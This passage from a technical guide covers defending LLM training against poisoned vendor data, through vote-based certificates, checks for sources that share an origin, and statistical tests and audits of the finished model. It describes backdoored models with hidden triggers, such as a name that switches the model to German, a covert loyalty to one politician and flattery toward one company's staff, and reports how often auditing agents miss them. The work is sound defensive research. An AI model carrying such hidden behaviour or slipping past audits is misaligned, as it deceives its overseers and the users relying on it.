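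*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. If every round fails, it chooses among the rejected answers using the probabilities the models gave them. The paper claims that the risk stays controlled because this fallback becomes negligibly rare when enough rounds are allowed. But if agreement is as rare as in the s = 1 medical test, the fallback would still supply nearly all the answers after 20 rounds. For medical advice, abstaining seems better than giving an answer that the sources couldn't agree on.

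### Votes with a certificate

Another approach discards the probabilities and counts votes, which makes it possible to prove how much poisoning a result can withstand. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash function to assign each training example to a part of the dataset based only on the example's content. They train one classifier on each part and return the label with the most votes. Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

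Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a request to a virtual assistant. Thirty-three choose "set an alarm", 12 choose "play music" and five choose something else. The attacker does best by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up, because each one narrows the gap by two. After ten such changes the count is 23 to 22, and the eleventh reverses it. The result therefore has a certificate for ten changes. In general, if V₁ and V₂ are the two highest counts, k changes cannot alter the result as long as

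V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, since the new version may be assigned to a different part. The certificate holds against any poison, including kinds nobody has thought of. It requires deterministic training, so that the same data always produces the same classifier.

Using more parts allows larger margins but leaves each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

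#### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify, because changing one token affects everything after it and the number of possible answers is enormous. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. An answer is stable if the attacker cannot change it, and valid if the attacker cannot make the models write a particular harmful token or phrase.

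Validity is usually much easier to certify. Suppose 20 models vote on what to mix with bleach, and "water" gets 12 votes, "soap" six, "salt" two and "ammonia" none. An attacker can make "soap" win by changing four votes, but needs to change seven to make "ammonia" win, because six would only produce a three-way tie with "water" and "soap". For longer text, the developer can have the models vote on every token and use the weakest certificate of any token, or have them vote on whole phrases. Phrase votes are faster to collect, but they split when the models word things differently.

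In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and trained a small model on each. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose another tool. Answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran all the models in turn.

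They also split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and poisoned 10% of it with a known attack. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble. That is far more poison than the certificates cover, so voting can help in practice even without a guarantee.

### When one partition is one source

A budget of 249 examples is of little use to a developer who buys data in bulk. A vendor that supplies a tenth of those 50,000 examples controls 5,000 of them, and the hash function would put about ten of them in each part. Narang and colleagues reject example-level budgets for this reason.

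The developer can fix this by making each source its own part. A malicious vendor then controls one vote, however much data it supplies. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. They divided the participants into groups, trained a model for each group and took a vote. The margin formula stays the same, but k now counts malicious participants. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, they guaranteed 81% accuracy on handwritten digits even if 100 participants were malicious.

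A developer with a handful of vendors gets much smaller numbers:

| Sources | Votes for the winner | Votes for the runner-up | Sources that could change without affecting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

With four sources, only a unanimous vote has a certificate, and it covers one bad source. The certificate means that the result would have been the same if any one vendor had supplied completely different data. It doesn't mean that the result is correct, because bad advice that all four vendors teach would also be certified.

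The guarantee also applies to the vote and doesn't automatically carry over to a student model trained on the winning answers. It would carry over only if every token of every training answer had a certificate and the prompts came from somewhere the vendors don't control.

### One actor behind several sources

All these methods count sources, so an attacker can defeat them by posing as more than one. Cao and colleagues give the example of someone simulating many smartphones on a powerful computer. Their system assigns participants to groups by a user ID fixed at registration, which stops an attacker from moving an existing account to a more useful group but not from registering more accounts.

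Suppose one actor controls f of m sources. It can push a habit through a quorum if f ≥ q, and it can block the benefit if the m − f honest sources are too few to reach q. To prevent both, the developer needs

f < q ≤ m − f,

which is possible only if f is less than half of m. With four sources, q = 3 protects against an actor who controls one of them. An actor who controls two can block the benefit at q = 3 and push through its own habit at q = 2. Recruiting more sources doesn't help if the same actor can supply a constant share of the newcomers.

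### Sources with a common origin

Honest vendors can also cause this problem if they generate their data with the same model or copy from the same flawed collection. As many vendors may then teach the fault as teach the useful behaviour, so no threshold can remove the fault and keep the useful behaviour.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Vendors who each choose the best model available may therefore share more errors than they expect.

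*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent sources. If N forecasts have errors of equal size and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

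N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.40 = 2.5, however many models the developer adds.

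These figures can't directly set a quorum for training data, because they describe how finished models answer questions, not the behaviour that datasets teach. Models can also make the same errors without a shared origin, because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how independent models should be expected to behave and on which models and questions are compared. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that data from ten vendors comes from ten independent sources.

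### What provenance checks can establish

To learn where the data came from (its provenance), a developer can ask each vendor who owns the company, which model generated its answers and which collections it drew on. If the replies show that some files share an origin, the developer should combine those files and train one teacher on them, so that they count as one source. For example, if three of five vendors used the same model, the developer has three sources instead of five, and a habit that comes from that model counts as coming from one source instead of three.

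This works only if enough sources still teach the skill. If one of the two other vendors doesn't teach it, only two of the three sources do, so q has to be 2. An unwanted habit taught by any two of the sources would then survive as well.

The developer can also look for connections that vendors haven't mentioned. Large numbers of identical prompts or answers would suggest copying, and shared mistakes can also point to a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. Source teachers all inherit the mistakes of the same base model, so when comparing them it would make more sense to count only mistakes that the base model doesn't make.

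Checks like these can show that two sources are connected, but they cannot prove that they are independent. A vendor may not know where its own supplier got the data, and an attacker can register several companies and give each a different story. Requiring a company registration or a signed contract makes this more expensive for the attacker and gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't help much with a hidden preference that an honest vendor passes on unknowingly.

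## Checking the finished model

Any of the defences can let some unwanted behaviour through, so whoever decides whether to release the trained model has to test it, whichever defence the developer used. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. the benefit the developer paid for
2. costs the developer already knows about
3. questions on unrelated subjects, for broad misalignment
4. prompts with features specific to each source's data
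5. a general audit for anything the other checks missed

The early checks are cheap, and a model that fails one doesn't need the later ones until the developer has fixed it.

### The benefit, known costs and unrelated subjects

To test the benefit, the developer needs examples whose labels it has checked itself, because examples held back from a vendor's file may have the same faults as the rest of the file. It should run the same test on the base model. Small differences in score are weak evidence of improvement. In Narang and colleagues' intent test, a score of 312 out of 360 had a 95% interval of about 83% to 90%, so a method that scores 316 is not clearly better.

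The known costs are whatever the source teachers showed when tested alone, plus anything that similar data has caused before.

Narang and colleagues used 64 questions on unrelated subjects, 56 of them distinct, and collected five answers to each. A judge model scored every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers did not count, even if they were harmful. A tester should also report how many answers were incoherent. In the experiment with six sources, 43 of the student's 320 medical answers fell below the coherence threshold. Answers cut off at the length limit cause a similar problem. In the experiment with intents and medical advice, the base model reached the limit in 184 of 320 answers to the broad questions, so its low count of misaligned answers is hard to interpret.

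### How much a count of zero rules out

The student that Narang and colleagues trained against visible prefixes wrote none in 320 answers. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from zero to zero, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the possible true rate p instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which

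|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n].

With p̂ = 0, squaring both sides and dividing by p gives

p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Answers, none of them bad | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 320 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

If a product writes a million answers a day, a rate of 1.2% means 12,000 bad ones.

#### Several answers to one prompt

The formula assumes that answers are independent, but the five answers to each medical question are not, because a model that gives bad advice once is likely to repeat it. Narang and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions. They drew 16 at random from the 16 medical questions, allowing repeats, and kept all five answers to each. They repeated the draw 10,000 times, calculated the rate of bad answers each time, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the rates.

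Resampling prompts, instead of treating every answer as independent, can change the interval considerably. When two of the four sources were bad, the pooled and merged models each gave 19 bad answers out of 80, for which the Wilson interval is 16% to 34%. Resampling prompts gave 16% to 31% for the pooled model but 8% to 43% for the merged one, whose bad answers were concentrated on fewer questions. Judging by the width of that interval, the merged model's 80 answers were about as informative as 22 independent ones.

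Resampling doesn't help when there are no bad answers, since every resample has none either. A cautious tester can instead use the Wilson formula with the number of prompts in place of the number of answers. This gives an upper limit of 19% for 16 prompts and 11% for 32. The limit is probably too pessimistic for a prefix that a source teaches on every kind of prompt, but it is reasonable for medical advice. A thousand prompts answered once give better evidence than a hundred answered ten times.

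None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. A second student trained with another random seed needs its own test.

### Measuring a change in preference

A preference is harder to test than a prefix because the base model already has one. Narang and colleagues' base model named eagles in 357 of 1,800 answers, and the consensus rule that wrote the student's training data named them in 385. The excess is

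385/1,800 − 357/1,800 = 21.39% − 19.83% = 1.56 percentage points.

If the answers are independent, the standard error of this difference is

√[(0.1983 × 0.8017 + 0.2139 × 0.7861)/1,800] = 1.35 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.1 to +4.2 points. The rule may have raised the preference slightly or not at all.

The researchers' cost score counts only increases, which changes the totals:

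| | Pandas, of 2,000 | Eagles, of 1,800 | Sum of both changes | Sum of increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92 | 357 | – | – |
| Consensus rule | 86 | 385 | 1.26 points | 1.56 points |
| Student | 103 | 352 | 0.27 points | 0.55 points |

Summing only the increases stops a fall in one preference from hiding a rise in another, but it also makes random variation look like a real increase. If a model's true preferences exactly match the base model's, each measured change is equally likely to be positive or negative. With negative changes counted as zero, the average change is about 0.4 standard errors. At these sample sizes the standard errors are 0.66 points for pandas and 1.33 for eagles, so an unchanged model would score about 0.8 points on average, which is more than the student's 0.55. With twenty animals, the same scoring method would make a harmless model look several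 points worse. A tester should report each change with its own interval and keep the sum as a summary.

### Abstentions

A system can look safe because it seldom answers, as consensus sampling did in Narang and colleagues' experiment with six sources:

| | Consensus sampling | Base-relative minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions answered | 89 of 320 | 320 of 320 |
| Bad answers, share of all questions | 2 of 320 (0.6%) | 5 of 320 (1.6%) |
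| Bad answers, share of those answered | 2 of 89 (2.2%) | 5 of 320 (1.6%) |
| Answers with the joke, share of all questions | 81 of 320 (25%) | 251 of 320 (78%) |

If abstentions count as safe, consensus sampling looks less than half as harmful as the other system. Among the answers it gave, its rate of bad advice was slightly higher, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The tester therefore needs both coverage, which is the share of questions answered, and the rate of harm among the answers. The rate of harm can still make a system look safer than it is if it abstains on the hardest questions, so a fairer comparison uses only the questions that both systems answered.

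Evaluators also need a rule, preferably set in advance, for counting answers that the judge can't classify. Each of the three student models in Narang and colleagues' medical experiment gave one such answer. Counting these answers as bad is safer for a release decision, and would raise the lowest count of bad answers from two to three.

### Errors of model judges

Few teams can read thousands of answers, so a model has to do most of the judging. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checked their judge model against labels assigned by hand. The judge's labels matched on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms. In one test the judge flagged 19 of 100 conversations, but only about 70% of its flags in that group were right, so the true number was probably nearer 13.

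If a judge catches a share r of bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, the share it flags is rp + f(1 − p), where p is the true rate of bad answers. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f)/(r − f).

If a judge flags 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and it flags 25 answers in 1,000, the estimated true rate after correcting for its errors is 1.7%. This correction is too uncertain to help much when the behaviour is rare. If only one answer in 1,000 is bad, the same judge flags about eleven, and ten of those are mistakes, so a person should read every flagged answer.

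Finding bad answers that the judge missed is harder. If a person reads 200 unflagged answers and finds nothing wrong, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1.9% of unflagged answers are bad. Giving the judge answers known to be bad is more efficient, and a harmful source teacher can supply plenty. The same judge should also check the base model's answers, without labels that identify the model, so that any over-flagging affects the results for both models.

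### Prompts built from each source's data

Ordinary prompts seldom contain a trigger. The backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied made the model answer in German only if the prompt contained the name Michael, and even then only 72% of the time. If one ordinary prompt in 2,000 mentions a Michael, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has only a 30% chance of producing at least one German answer, and the tester might well dismiss that answer as a glitch.

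A developer who knows which source each example came from can test the model much more effectively. For each source, the tester lists features that are common in its prompts and rare in the others', such as a name, a greeting, a system prompt or an output format. The tester then adds each feature to questions unrelated to the training task, and asks the same questions with a neutral substitute. Clarke and colleagues' evaluation is a good example. They asked ten conversational questions with the name Michael, with two other names from the training data, with two names that weren't in it, and with no name. If the student model answers in German only when the name is Michael, the name is the trigger. The tester has reason to keep looking after finding one trigger, because one of their student models learned five backdoors at once, each with its own name and language.

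Some triggers are topics, like fish and the sea in the recipe experiment, and a tester can't simply add a topic to a question. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers poison that a whole type of task activates, so there is no phrase to insert or remove. To test for both, the tester needs normal requests that cover each source's usual topics and each type of task in its data.

As in the reward-hacking experiment, a near match to the trigger can set off the behaviour. In one backdoor that Draganov and colleagues built, mentioning Ronald Reagan made models favour Catholicism. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, more than mentioning jazz or robotics. A feature that raises the rate of the behaviour only a little may be close to a stronger trigger, so the tester should try variations of it. The method is weakest against a trigger that appears in few of a source's examples and looks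 like ordinary text, because the tester may never put it on the list.

### What audits have found and missed

In a general audit, the auditor, usually an AI agent, questions the model without a fixed list of behaviours to look for and follows up on anything odd. The results so far justify running audits, but they give little reason to trust a model that passes one.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied a situation close to that of a developer with purchased data. Their agent could use the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model, and gave each training job a risk score. They ran 20 audits on each of eight models trained with known attacks and five trained on harmless data. The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts:

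| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The above, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The agent found almost nothing by asking questions alone. It did far better when it could read the data and build prompts from it. Source-specific tests use the same idea. The 56.2% detection rate in the last row is unreliable because it depends on accepting a 1% false alarm rate, which is a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. Avoiding that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. The third row looks like the better choice.

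The agent caught subliminal learning less often than any other attack. Some false alarms had a real basis, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. This required only the data and the ability to question the models.

Suppose that 5% of training jobs contain poison, and that an audit detects 47.7% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is poisoned falls only from 5% to 2.7%.

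Audits without the training data did worse on narrow behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in a harmful way, but only in certain conversations. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to activate it. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never found the behaviour, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. Once they knew the name, the best technique exposed the behaviour in at most 17% of answers. Swapping in other politicians' names helped auditors with full information confirm the target, because audits succeeded 18% of the time with the right name and 4–8% with the others. A tester who suspects a source of promoting a company can swap company names in the same way.

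In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours, most of which no longer disclosed the behaviour when asked. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent had ten guesses per run, so these figures overstate how often a single guess would be right. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it, which is a problem for a developer who buys examples.

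Having a model write the user's side of the conversation, a technique from that study, could help find triggers. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this when it chatted with them. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at that company, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

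An audit needs a clean model for comparison. When Draganov and colleagues put direct questions to models with a planted preference, a judge flagged something suspicious every time, but it also did so in 30% of cases with a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger.

Newer methods examine or alter the model itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little further training on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, though nobody has yet compared the method properly with other audits. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot suspicious edits to a model's weights. This helps with a downloaded model whose weights someone has edited directly,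 which is a different problem from poisoned training data.

### An acceptance plan for four sources

Take the four vendors whose data teaches a model to sort customer requests. Suppose that the source teachers revealed a slogan, a preference for one brand and unsafe medical advice, and that the base model already names the brand in 2% of product recommendations. The developer decides on these limits before seeing any results:

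| Check | Prompts, with one answer each | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests | 1,000 requests with checked labels | at least 873 are correct |
| Slogan | 1,000 ordinary requests | at most 3 answers contain it |
| Brand | 1,000 requests for product advice | at most 26 answers name it, if the base model names it in 20 |
| Medical advice | 1,000 medical questions | at most 11 answers are bad |
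| Unrelated subjects | 1,000 varied questions | at most 11 answers are misaligned |
| Source features | 5 features for each source, 100 questions each, with and without the feature | no increase that a second test confirms |
| General audit | 10 audits with access to the data, then one review | no finding that a new test confirms |

The counts come from requirements the developer chose: accuracy above 85%, slogans below 1%, a rise of less than two points in brand mentions, and harmful answers below 2%. The unfavourable end of each 95% interval has to meet the requirement. A model sold for medical use would need stricter limits and more questions. Limits also have to be realistic for the base model, which gave about 1% misaligned answers in Narang and colleagues' six-source experiment.

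If the limit is 11 bad answers in 1,000, a model with a true rate of 0.5% nearly always passes, one with 1% passes about 70% of the time, and one with 2% passes about 2% of the time. Unclassifiable answers count as bad. The model must also answer at least 980 of every 1,000 prompts, so that it can't pass by abstaining.

Testing the source features takes 4,000 answers, half of them to the neutral versions. One of the five versions for each source should combine all of that source's features, in case the trigger is a combination. If each of the 20 comparisons has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. The developer therefore repeats any suspicious comparison with 500 new questions before acting on it.

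What to do after a failure depends on the check:

- If the model sorts badly, the developer looks at how many source teachers learned the skill. Requiring fewer sources to agree may restore it, as may better data from the vendor that doesn't teach it.
- If a known cost or misalignment is too common, the developer runs the same questions on the source teachers to see which vendors teach it. It can then replace those vendors' answers, drop a vendor or require more sources to agree.
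- If a source's feature triggers something, the developer removes or standardises the feature in the data and trains again. When the feature is the subject matter itself, dropping the source is safer.
- If an audit finds something new, the developer writes a test for it with at least 500 prompts and adds it to the known costs.

After any change, the developer has to rerun every check on new prompts, because a repair can reduce the benefit or bring back another problem. The developer should also limit the number of attempts in advance. A model that gives bad medical advice 1.5% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing the check for it. If the developer trains five equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three.
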